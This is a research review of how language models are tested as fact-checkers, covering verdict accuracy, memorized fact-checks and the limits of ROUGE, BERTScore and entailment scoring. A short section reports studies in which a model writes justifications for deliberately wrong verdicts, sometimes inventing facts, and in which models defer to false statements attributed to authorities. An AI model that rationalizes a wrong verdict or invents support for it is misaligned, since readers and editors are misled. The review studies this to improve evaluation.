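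Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how evidence published after a claim affects the verdict. They used AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, and dated as many of the evidence pages as they could. Among the pages with a reliable date, 18.8% were newer than the claim. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, judged 78.2% of claims correctly with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. Much of this difference came from claims for which the researchers found no earlier evidence. For claims with some earlier evidence, the gain was 3.1 points. On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims involving numbers, hardly any evidence was newer than the claim, and adding it made no significant difference.

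Their cut-off is the date of the claim, which is stricter than Glockner's and arguably too strict for judging a fact-checker, because useful evidence often appears between the claim and the fact-check. For example, Alt News was right to use the tweet in which OpIndia's editor called the screenshot a fake, even though she could only have posted it after the screenshot existed.

### Fact-checks the model has already read

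Language models are trained on web text that probably includes many published fact-checks, so a model may have learned the verdict on a claim before it is given any evidence. Lu and Setiawan tested for this by asking Qwen3-14B about 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then asking again with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. For example, the model rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true with the names in place and as certainly false with the placeholders.

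Hiding a name also makes an unfamiliar claim harder to judge. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made. It correctly identified more true claims after the change, so they attribute most of Qwen's drop to memory. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL is so weak that it would have scored better by calling every claim false. Still, a second recent model, phi-4, showed the same drop as Qwen.

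Lu and Setiawan studied verdicts and did not use WatClaimCheck, so their figures do not measure how much of a fact-check article a model can memorize. Such memorization is possible, because ExClaim's claims all date from March 2021 or earlier and the articles about them have been online for years. A model that had memorized the Alt News article could mention the fonts without any support from the evidence documents, which would make its article more like the reference. AmbiguousSnopes is newer, and Struß and colleagues described it as still private when they announced the competition, but the Snopes articles behind it are public and newer models may have been trained on them too. Competitors could also look up the published articles. Struß and colleagues gave this as one reason for relying mostly on scores that do not compare a submission with the reference.

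### Several articles about one claim

Each record has one reference article because its claim, rating, links and text all come from a single organisation's web page. If two organisations check the same rumour, the result is two separate records, usually with different wording and evidence. None of the datasets in the table groups such records together. This causes the single-reference problem, in which a generated article has only one human article to match, although many others would be acceptable.

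Existing fact-checks could supply the material for a better dataset. At least five other organisations checked the OpIndia screenshot. The Quint's *Morphed Screenshot of OpIndia Article on Greta Thunberg Goes Viral* also compared the layout with the real website, but pointed to an orange highlight under the "Home" tab and to the width of the main image. It then traced the photograph to a picture of another girl on Pixabay, a free image library, and found that a French satirical website had put Thunberg's face on it in 2019. Atienza (2021), in *Did This Indian News Outlet Falsely Report That Greta Thunberg Is A Muslim Woman?*, relied more on OpIndia's denials and added where Thunberg was born and who her parents are. Factly combined the orange highlight, the denials and the Pixabay photograph. Kumar (2021), in *An image on social media falsely claims...*, also concluded that the claim was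 false.

An editor could reasonably have published any of these articles, but a generated article that closely followed The Quint's article would share little with the Alt News reference beyond the conclusion.

Researchers could build a dataset with several articles per claim by searching existing collections for overlapping fact-checks. CIMPLE Explorer, an online database of fact-checks, lists Atienza's article, and Google's search tool covers many organisations. However, CIMPLE's list of people, places and things in that article includes the planet Mars and an Indian fertiliser company, so people would need to check any automatic matches.

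It can also be unclear whether two fact-checks address the same claim. NewsMeter's *No, Greta Thunberg was not born into a Muslim family* (2021) concerns the same screenshot, but its headline addresses a claim about Thunberg, while Alt News addressed a claim about OpIndia. If OpIndia had published the story, the claim about OpIndia would have been true, but the one about Thunberg would still have been false.

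The evidence would have to be pooled as well. A program given only Alt News's four documents cannot include the Pixabay photograph, so it would be unfair to penalize the omission. Copyright also makes the result harder to share. Khan and colleagues, for example, release WatClaimCheck only on request and for non-commercial research, under an exception in Canadian law.

Finally, the organisations would need to agree on the verdict, since an article written to support "half true" is a poor reference for one written to support "mostly false". All six agreed about the screenshot, but it was an easy case. On a more complicated claim, organisations that agree about the facts may still give different ratings because they use different scales. Someone would have to decide whether Snopes's "mixture" is close enough to PolitiFact's "half true" for both articles to serve as references.

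Viral hoaxes would probably be the easiest claims to collect several fact-check articles for, and half-true political statements, which most need more than one reference, would probably be the hardest.

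## How accurately language models reach verdicts

In the article-writing task, a fact-checker has already reached the verdict. To save more time, a newsroom might have a language model decide the verdict too, but an article based on a wrong verdict will mislead readers however well it is written. Researchers usually test models' verdicts by comparing them with those published by professional fact-checkers.

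### Accuracy and macro-F1

*Accuracy* is the share of claims that a program labels correctly. It can make a poor program look good when most claims have the same label. In the Spanish test data for a 2025 competition on numerical claims, 1,539 of the 1,806 claims are false, so a program that always answered "false" would be 85% accurate.

*Macro-F1* corrects for this. For each label, *precision* is the share of claims given the label that deserve it, and *recall* is the share of claims deserving the label that the program gave it to. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "false" would score 0.92 on "false" and 0 on the other two labels, giving a macro-F1 of 0.31.

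Accuracy and macro-F1 both tend to fall as labels become finer. PolitiFact has six ratings: "true", "mostly true", "half true", "mostly false" (formerly "barely true"), "false" and "pants on fire". Suppose a model rates 60 claims, ten from each rating. For each rating, it gets six claims right and misses the other four by one step, two in each direction where the scale allows. Its accuracy and macro-F1 are both 0.60. Merging the top three ratings into "true" and the bottom three into "false" leaves only four of the 24 misses as errors, so both scores rise to 0.93, although the model's original answers are the same.

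### Claims about numbers

The Spanish data come from a CheckThat! task that V, Setty and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims*. Teams labelled claims about quantities or dates as true, false or conflicting, using web evidence. The organisers had excluded fact-checking sites from that evidence. One English claim is that discretionary spending rose by more than 20% in two years, or by more than 80% including the stimulus. A checker has to verify both figures, since one could be right and the other wrong.

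Ten teams entered in English, and only one, LIS, beat the strongest earlier result. The improvement does not seem to be statistically significant. LIS also won in Spanish and Arabic with much the same system, but its macro-F1 was 50.34 out of 100 in Spanish and 96.15 in Arabic. V and colleagues give the lack of a "conflicting" label in the Arabic data as one reason for the gap. The Arabic data also had more training claims, split more evenly between true and false, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gap.

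### AVeriTeC: credit only with evidence

AVeriTeC, the dataset that Lu and Setiawan used to study late evidence, also tests whether a system found good evidence for its verdict, because a system can guess the right label without finding any. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built the dataset from 4,568 claims fact-checked by 50 organisations and recorded the evidence for each claim as questions and answers.

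One claim, from November 2020, is that the USA had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. The answers to the first two questions about it put total emissions at 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472.3 million in 2017. A third question is whether emissions rose after 2017, and the answer is that carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The other possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

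*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators prepared the newest test claims. One person extracts the claim from a fact-check article and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. A second writes questions, finds the answers and chooses a verdict. A third sees only the claim, questions and answers, and also chooses a verdict. If the two verdicts match, the evidence is probably sufficient and the claim goes into the dataset. If not, two more people repeat the process. If they also disagree, the claim is discarded.

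Competing systems receive the claim, its date and its speaker. For each claim, they search a store of about 1,000 web addresses, including the annotators' sources, and return evidence with a verdict. The scorer compares this evidence with the annotators' and credits a correct verdict only if the match passes a threshold.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) reports that 18 of 21 submissions to the 2024 competition beat the baseline and that the winner, TUDA_MAI, scored 63%. The scorer compared evidence using METEOR, a measure based on matching words, which can penalise good alternative evidence. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim about drinking in South Africa. One system might find that the country ranked ninth in Africa, and another that its average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Both facts help to settle the claim, but they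 share few words. People's ratings of the evidence that systems found had almost no correlation with the 2024 scores.

The organisers therefore switched to the method from *Ev2R* (2024) for the 2025 competition. A language model splits the annotators' evidence into small facts and checks how many of them the system's evidence supports. It must support more than half, so if there are four facts, it must support at least three. The new scores correlated at about 0.41 with people's ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had covered. This is a clear improvement, but the method still assumes that one set of evidence is the right one.

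The 2025 winner, CTU AIC, scored 33.17%, about half the previous year's winning score. The two scores are not comparable because the scorer changed, the 2025 claims were more recent, and systems had to use freely downloadable models, run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports scores under both the old and new methods for five of that year's systems. EFC ranked first of the five under the old method (0.49) and last under the new one (0.20), while CTU AIC moved from fourth (0.41) to first (0.33).

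No 2025 system scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", and some systems stopped using these labels. This lowers a system's overall score only a little, because 71.9% of the test claims are refuted. A system can therefore do well in the competition without ever identifying a half-truth. Numerical claims were difficult here too, with an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.30 for claims about events and properties.

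*ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems by their verdicts alone, on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. InFact, the 2024 winner, was 72.4% accurate, and HerO, the runner-up, reached 75.2%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 53.2% without any evidence, which is less than the 61% it would have got by answering "refuted" every time.

### Web search and curated context

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek assign PolitiFact's six ratings. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and could also answer "not enough information". The main comparison covers 6,137 claims.

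Without web search, the standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. Among the models that generate reasoning before they answer, those that improved on their standard versions gained 0.06 on average, and one did worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, while Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page. Some of GPT-4o's gain probably came from finding PolitiFact's published verdicts, because 46% of its responses linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim.

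The researchers then gave the models "curated context". GPT-3.5 summarised 24,451 PolitiFact articles, and a search program selected the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim. Macro-F1 rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90, the highest of the standard models.

However, each summary came with PolitiFact's verdict, and the top three included the article about the claim itself 96% of the time, so a model usually only had to recognise the right summary and copy the rating. This is good evidence that models can reuse earlier fact-checks, the second stage of the pipeline. A new claim has no such summary, so the result is much weaker evidence for DeVerna and colleagues' broader conclusion that models can reason well enough and mainly lack the right information.

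In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separately tested how well a model finds evidence and how well it uses it. They ran a small open model on 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a harder version of FEVER. The model first searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence, where the right passage was easy to find. When it searched the full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own search methods did not recover the loss.

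The system had trouble using evidence as well as finding it. With the small collections, it answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. The model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these cases the model did not decide either way, and in the other 18 the system's automatic checks overturned its decision. One overturned verdict concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them and reasoned correctly that this refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The automatic checks found no passage that supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

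### Newer models on newer claims

The models that DeVerna and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test. It adds 1,000 claims every quarter from professional fact-checks in 54 languages, and many of the claims include images or video. Each claim has an "integrity" score from −1 to 1. A claim gets a low score if it is false, misrepresents an image or video, or is technically true but leaves out context that would change how people understand it.

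The models rated claims from the first three months of 2026, after their training data ended. The rules exclude evidence published after the claim. To calculate accuracy, the researchers divided the scale into three or seven bands.

| Model | Three bands, no search | Three bands, with search | Seven bands, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 60.8% |
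| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% | 38.4% |

Search helped every model in the table, and most of the newer ones did far better than GPT-4o. As before, scores were lower when the rating scale had more bands. Some of that drop reflects uncertainty in the dataset's ratings, because human annotators agreed with them in 97.5% of cases with three bands but only 69.1% with seven.

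Rothermel and colleagues prefer to measure mean squared error, which penalises calling a true claim false much more heavily than being unsure about it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, 0.18, which is roughly equivalent to giving the opposite verdict on one claim in 22 and exactly the right verdict on all the others. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable limit for acceptable fact-checking.

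The claims are partly synthetic. Fact-checkers seldom publish articles about acceptable claims, so language models created most of these by correcting false ones. The researchers found no noticeable sign that this made them easier to judge. Still, Gemini 3 Flash reached 81.4% without looking anything up, so a model can apparently guess many of the answers from a claim's plausibility or wording.

*SciTrue* (2026) tested even newer models on a narrower task, judging scientific claims against tables and figures. The models did worse with figures than with tables, by only 1.8 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but by 14.4 for the smaller open model Qwen3-VL-30B. Claude Fable 5's small gap is encouraging for checking claims based on charts, though the models did not have to search for evidence.

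### When the supplied verdict is wrong

If a fact-checker gives a model the wrong verdict, the model could point out the error or write a persuasive case for it, as one of Sahnan's experts had seen. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) measured how often LLaDA-8B, a small model, defends wrong verdicts, using AVeriTeC claims and their evidence. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA starts with blanks and can fill them in any order. Devasier could therefore insert a wrong verdict, keep it unchanged, and have the model write a justification around it.

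In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. In the other 56% the model defended the error, usually with faulty logic (37% of all cases) and sometimes with invented facts (13%). For example, one claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date, so the model invented a date in September and called the claim wrong. Another claim falsely stated that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. The evidence indicated that the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda, and the model treated this as proof that it had been removed. An editor would find the second error harder to catch, because the justification uses a fact from the evidence.

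Devasier then masked words such as "true" and "false" in LLaDA's justifications and had the model choose a verdict based on them. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it read justifications by human annotators. The flawed justifications could therefore mislead the model that wrote them, but the study did not test whether they would mislead people.

These percentages may not apply to current models. LLaDA is small, its justifications were only a few dozen words long, and it could not change the verdict or refuse the task. A chatbot could reply that the verdict looks wrong, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would do so reliably. Models challenged false statements less often in ordinary requests for information than when users asked them to verify something, and they often mixed corrections with agreement. They also challenged a statement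 less when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend, and they might defer to a professional's verdict in the same way. Neither study had a current model write a full article for a wrong verdict, so it is not clear how often one would object. It would make sense to ask the model to check the verdict in a separate request before asking it to write.

### What a correct verdict leaves out

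A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) studied 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific paper. Expert reviewers had explained what was wrong with each claim. Given the full paper and detailed instructions, GPT-5 called the claims incorrect 75% of the time, Qwen3-32B 73% and Claude Opus 4.7 45%. With shorter instructions, GPT-5's figure fell to 33%.

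The researchers then broke each explanation into lines of argument, each leading from the paper's findings to a particular fallacy such as hasty generalisation. GPT-5 reached the right verdict with reasoning like the expert's for 32.1% of the claims, Qwen for 15.5% and Claude for 8.3%. Reasoning that differed from the expert's was often sound, though. Ghafoor and colleagues checked whether the other arguments were faithful to the paper, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict, and then accepted between 80% and 87% of each model's arguments. An article based on a rejected argument would justify the right rating with faulty reasoning.

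All three models called more of the claims incorrect when they had not seen the paper at all, with GPT-5 doing so for 85% of claims and Claude for 77%. They may have memorized the published reviews, or they may simply tend to call health claims incorrect. The test contained no true claims, so a model that called every claim incorrect would get a perfect score. The findings about reasoning are also tentative because the tested models helped grade the arguments and one researcher did the manual checks alone.

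The 2026 CheckThat! task on numerical claims is meant to assess reasoning as well as verdicts. Struß and colleagues supply 20 pieces of model-generated reasoning for each claim, and competitors rank them and give a verdict. However, the scoring treats reasoning as good if it leads to the correct verdict, so a flawed argument can still count as good.

These tests also tend to settle what a claim means before a model sees it. AVeriTeC's annotators rewrite claims to stand alone and drop those on which people repeatedly disagree. Rothermel and colleagues also rewrite their claims, and leave claims with several possible meanings to future work. Both choices make scoring more reliable, but they remove some of a fact-checker's hardest decisions. Suppose an annotator had rewritten the Plaid Cymru post to say that the youth unemployment rate in Wales was about one in six. A model could correctly rate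 that sentence "true" without encountering the problem Full Fact found, that readers would take the figure to mean one in six of all young people.

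## Scoring an article against a single human-written one

A verdict is fairly easy to score because a system's label either matches the fact-checker's or doesn't. An article is harder to score because it has no single correct wording, order or choice of evidence, yet the datasets hold only one human-written article per claim. Sahnan and colleagues warn that an acceptable article can score lower on similarity to the human-written one merely because its style differs. This single-reference problem affects every measure that compares a generated article with the human-written one, though some more than others.

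### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries, is still the most popular of these measures. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found it in 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts have in common. If the generated text has *a* words, the reference has *b* words, and *m* of them match, then:

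precision = m / a

recall = m / b

F1 = 2m / (a + b)

A repeated word counts only as many times as it occurs in both texts. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but takes word order into account. Its *m* is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

Suppose the reference article contains the sentence "Human activity caused most of the rise in carbon dioxide". Here is how four other sentences score against it:

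| Generated sentence | Is it right? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity caused most of the increase in carbon dioxide | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Volcanic activity caused most of the rise in carbon dioxide | No | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Burning fossil fuels explains nearly all the extra CO2 | Yes, as a paraphrase | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Carbon dioxide caused most of the rise in human activity | No, it is nonsense | 1.00 | 0.60 |

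The first two sentences each change one word of the reference. One change is a synonym and the other makes the sentence false, but both sentences still match nine of the ten words. The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (9 + 10), or about 0.11. The nonsense sentence gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it uses the same words as the reference. Its ROUGE-L score is lower, at 0.60, because the longest series of words in the same order as in the reference is "caused most of the rise in", but this is still far above the paraphrase's score.

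BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on both the word and its context. Words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, and equals 1 when they are the same. The program finds the most similar reference word for each word in the generated text, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Recall is the average when each reference word is instead matched to the most similar generated word, and F1 combines the two as before.

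This should raise the paraphrase's score, because "CO2" now gets some credit for resembling "carbon" or "dioxide". It does much less to penalize the false sentence about volcanoes. Nine words of that sentence also appear in the reference, in nearly the same context, so it probably still scores higher than the paraphrase.

### Comparing meaning in both directions

A third measure uses entailment. Sahnan and colleagues reported one version, and the organisers of the 2026 CheckThat! competition used another as one of their four scores. It is the only one of the four that uses the human article, as the other three concern citations. Truong and Tian see the four scores as a shift away from how good an article seems to a reader and towards faithfulness to the supplied sources.

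Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, describe how the competition's version works. The scoring program cuts both articles into chunks of three sentences. A classifier then compares each chunk with every chunk of the other article and estimates the probability of entailment. The program keeps only the highest probability for each chunk, averages these over the generated article, does the same for the reference, and takes the mean of the two averages. If the generated article has chunks g₁ to g_K and the reference has chunks r₁ to r_N, the formula is:

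score = ½ × [ (1/K) × Σᵢ maxⱼ e(gᵢ, rⱼ) + (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ e(rⱼ, gᵢ) ]

Here e(x, y) is the classifier's entailment probability when it compares chunk x with chunk y. The first average works like precision and drops when the generated article contains something the reference doesn't. The second works like recall and drops when the generated article leaves something out.

A good classifier would correctly give the volcano sentence a score near 0, because it contradicts the reference and neither sentence entails the other. The paraphrase would score lower than it should because it is more specific than the reference. If burning fossil fuels explains nearly all the extra CO2, then human activity caused most of the rise. The reverse does not follow, since "human activity" also covers clearing forests, for example, and "most" is weaker than "nearly all". An ideal classifier would therefore give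 a probability near 1 in one direction and near 0 in the other, for a score of about 0.5.

Whole articles have the same difficulty. Imagine a perfect classifier that gives 1 to pairs of chunks with the same meaning and 0 to all other pairs. A generated article and its reference have ten chunks each, and seven of them match. The other three generated chunks contain accurate background that the human writer left out. The score is ½ × (7/10 + 7/10) = 0.70. It would still be 0.70 if those three chunks were invented or contradicted the reference, because the formula uses only the probability of entailment. Many classifiers of this type can distinguish a contradiction from a statement that is merely new, but the score doesn't use that information.

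Short articles lose marks too, even when everything in them matches the reference. Hasan and colleagues instructed their system to write 250 to 450 words, and a 350-word article is about a sixth as long as the competition's average reference article. If each of its chunks matched a different chunk of the reference perfectly, the score would be ½ × (1 + 1/6), or about 0.58. A dense chunk might match several reference chunks and recover some of the loss.

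Cutting the text into chunks also makes the score sensitive to sentence order. Suppose a reference has six sentences, split into the chunks 1–2–3 and 4–5–6. A generated article with the same sentences in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 would have the chunks 1–4–2 and 5–3–6. No chunk in either article contains all the facts in any chunk of the other, so with a strict classifier the score could fall close to zero, although the two articles contain exactly the same statements.

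Actual classifiers are less strict and less accurate. Galat and Rizoiu concluded from their experiments that chunks written in the style of published fact-checks score higher whether or not their facts match, which competitors could exploit. When they added a stock sentence with no match in the human-written article to the opening of each article, the entailment score fell by 0.032.

### Acceptable differences and real errors

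Two good fact-check articles on the same claim can open differently, for example with the verdict or with how the claim spread. They can also differ in emphasis, with one focusing mainly on the speaker's figures and the other on what the speaker left out. They may cite different sources for the same fact, follow different house styles, or even interpret the claim differently.

All of these measures treat real errors, such as false statements, misattributed quotations and arguments with a missing step, the same way as acceptable differences, because both are text that does not match the reference. The measures also do not account for how much each part of an article matters. Full Fact's piece on Welsh prescriptions depends on a candidate's promise in a televised debate. A generated article that left out the promise would have no argument, whereas one that left out when Eluned Morgan made the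 original remark would lose only a detail. If each fact occupied one chunk of the reference, both omissions would lower the score by the same amount.

A generated article can interpret a claim differently from the reference and still be acceptable. For example, an article that checked George Osborne's claim about household income against quarterly figures could be sound even if the reference used annual ones. But an article that treated Plaid Cymru's "one in six" as a statement about the official unemployment rate would miss the point of the fact-check. Deciding which interpretations are reasonable takes knowledge of how people would understand the claim, which no comparison of the two texts can supply.

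Research on summaries suggests how much competent human writing varies. Casola and colleagues used three collections with four to eleven human summaries of most documents, and scored each summary against the others for the same document. The average ROUGE-L scores were only 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100, although they should be high if similarity to a human text were a good sign of quality. In SummEval, the collection with the most summaries, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same news article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, compared with under 20 points for the highest- and lowest-scoring computer systems.

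The choice of reference also changed which systems seemed best. Casola and colleagues repeatedly picked human summaries at random as references and ranked the systems each time. With one reference per document, the ROUGE rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs were negatively correlated. BERTScore was more consistent on SummEval but not on GUMSum, which covers twelve kinds of text. All the measures gave fairly stable rankings on the third collection, probably because its summaries are only about a dozen words long.

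These were short summaries, and full articles may behave differently. Two long texts on the same subject share many common words even when their claims differ, which would raise ROUGE-1. But the writer of a 2,000-word article makes many more choices than the writer of a 50-word summary, and has more freedom over sources and structure, so the choice of reference probably matters at least as much.

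### More references, or rewritten ones

One remedy is to collect several human articles for each claim. Sahnan and colleagues cite Sheng et al. (2024) for the finding that ROUGE and BERTScore are less reliable with only one reference. Casola and colleagues found that rankings generally became more stable as they added references. On SummEval, though, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

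Stable scores can still be wrong, so Casola and colleagues also compared them with human ratings of the summaries. For summaries by systems built before large language models, extra references brought the scores closer to the ratings. For summaries by four newer models, they made no difference or made the agreement slightly worse. This suggests that extra references help less when the writing is fluent and has few obvious errors. It is not strong evidence against using several references, because the correlations were weak to begin with and the ratings of the newer summaries came from just three students.

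Scoring an article against several references also requires a way to combine the scores. Taking the highest score suits fact-checking in principle, because an article should need to resemble only one acceptable treatment of the claim. Taking the average favours articles that resemble all the references a little, and would penalise an unusual but sound approach. However, Casola and colleagues found that average ROUGE scores gave more stable rankings than the highest scores did.

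Human articles are expensive, so researchers have also tried rewording the references they already have. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, used language models to produce varied versions of each reference, and the scores then agreed better with human ratings. *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (2023) reports a similar improvement for systems that write questions about a text. In that study, rewording by ChatGPT without examples or by GPT-3 with three examples improved the agreement considerably, and GPT-3 without examples did worse.

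Suppose a model rewrites the carbon dioxide reference as "Humans are responsible for most of the extra CO2". The correct paraphrase now shares three words with the reference instead of one, and its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.11 to 0.33. The false sentence about volcanoes scores 0.32 against the new version, so its large advantage disappears if the new version replaces the original. If the program keeps both references and takes the highest score, the false sentence still gets 0.90 by matching the original. Under that rule, adding references can never lower a bad article's score, although it can raise a good one's.

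*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found something similar in machine translation. It tested BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, on 22 translation systems. Paraphrased references produced much lower scores than the standard ones, but those scores agreed better with human judgments, especially for the best translations. Using several references together did not improve on the best set of paraphrases. Adding paraphrases to the standard references hardly changed the number of matching phrases, because the translations still matched the standard ones.

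Rewording a reference solves only part of the problem for fact-check articles. Model-written paraphrases of the Alt News article about the OpIndia screenshot would all still rely on the font and the centred text, and none would include The Quint's finding that the photograph came from a free image library. Casola and colleagues add that text from language models varies less than human text and has patterns of its own, so scoring against model-written references could favour articles written by a similar model.

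*RevisEval* (2024) avoids some of these problems by having a language model revise the system's own answer and using the revised version as the reference. When revising a fact-check, the model would keep an unusual order or choice of sources if nothing was wrong with it, so the article would lose marks mainly for what needed correcting. However, the score would depend on whether the model noticed the errors. A professional editor could revise the article instead, which would take longer but also show how much work the draft needed before publication.

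### Scoring without a reference

Reference-free measures assess the generated text without a human article, usually with another model and sometimes with the source documents. They avoid the single-reference problem and take less work, since nobody has to write and check a reference. Scoring a second human text as if a machine had written it can show whether references are doing harm. *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation* (2024) reports such a test, using new human-validated questions that a good measure should rate at least as highly as generated ones. The reference-based measures failed to do this. A reference-free alternative, which used a language model to score qualities such as naturalness and whether the question had an answer, separated good questions from flawed ones and agreed better with human judgments.

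Researchers could run the same test on fact-checks. The measure would fail if The Quint's article about the screenshot scored lower against the Alt News article than a generated draft that fact-checkers would refuse to publish.

The evidence for reference-free scoring has been mixed, partly because the term covers very different programs. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) criticises word-matching measures for assuming that the human reference is correct and complete. But the grammar-based measures it examines as an alternative give high scores to readable text unrelated to the input. In 2023 Tang and colleagues still described reference-free measures as agreeing less with people than reference-based ones do. A January 2025 survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, reported that agreement with human ratings had improved.

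Deutsch, Dror and Roth show in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that using a reference-free measure amounts to evaluating one text-generating model with another. Such a measure favours systems that resemble its own model and can give lower scores to better texts, including human-written ones. They recommend using these measures to study how a system behaves, not to measure progress on a task. Better models make fewer bad judgments, but the problem remains because a model that misses a flaw when writing may also miss it when grading.

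Whether to keep references also depends on how good they are. *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) compares automatic scores with human judgments of 75 counter-arguments. Reference-based scores agreed poorly with the human judgments, and language models acting as judges agreed best. The human evaluators and all three model judges ranked the human-written counter-arguments used as references last, so similarity to them is a poor measure of quality. Published fact-checks are a different case, since the experts in Sahnan's study rated them above every generated article.

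### What a reference is still good for

A published fact-check records an expert's decisions about what the claim means, which of several documents settles it and what readers might misunderstand. A program given only the evidence has to make those decisions itself before it can check whether an article got them right.

In the invented example of the mayor's burglary figures, the weaker version quoted every figure correctly but never added the shed and garage thefts back in. A program that checked each figure against its source would find no errors. Comparing the weaker version with a human-written article could reveal the omission, because the human-written article would include that step.

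In the competition, Hasan and colleagues' system beat the organisers' baseline, a simple request to GPT-5-mini, on the citation scores but did worse on entailment (0.245 against 0.298). They infer that their articles cited suitable sources for individual sentences but did not reproduce the reasoning that led from the evidence to the verdict. The articles' short length may also have lowered the entailment score, so the result does not prove their explanation. Still, the citation scores alone would have given them no reason to suspect a problem with the reasoning.

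A reference could be more useful if a fact-checker marked the few points that any sound article about the claim must make, and the generated article were scored on those points instead of its resemblance to the whole reference. For the Welsh prescriptions claim, the points might be that Reform's manifesto did not mention free prescriptions, that its candidate had publicly promised to keep them, and that such a promise counts as a commitment. An article could then put the points in any order, add background or cite a different report of the debate without losing marks. The fact-checker would have to choose the points for each claim, and an ambiguous claim might need a separate list for each reasonable interpretation.

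## Scoring facts and citations, and using a model as the judge

A program can check an article fact by fact, so its wording matters less. It can also test whether each cited source supports its sentence, or pass the whole article to a language model for grading. These methods catch errors that comparison with a human-written text misses. But most of them check statements one at a time, and a fact-check also has to connect its statements into an argument.

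### Checking one fact at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. They check each fact against a knowledge source, such as Wikipedia, and report the share it supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

FActScore checks individual facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. In the main test, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity's system, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. An automatic version of the measure had an error rate below 2%.

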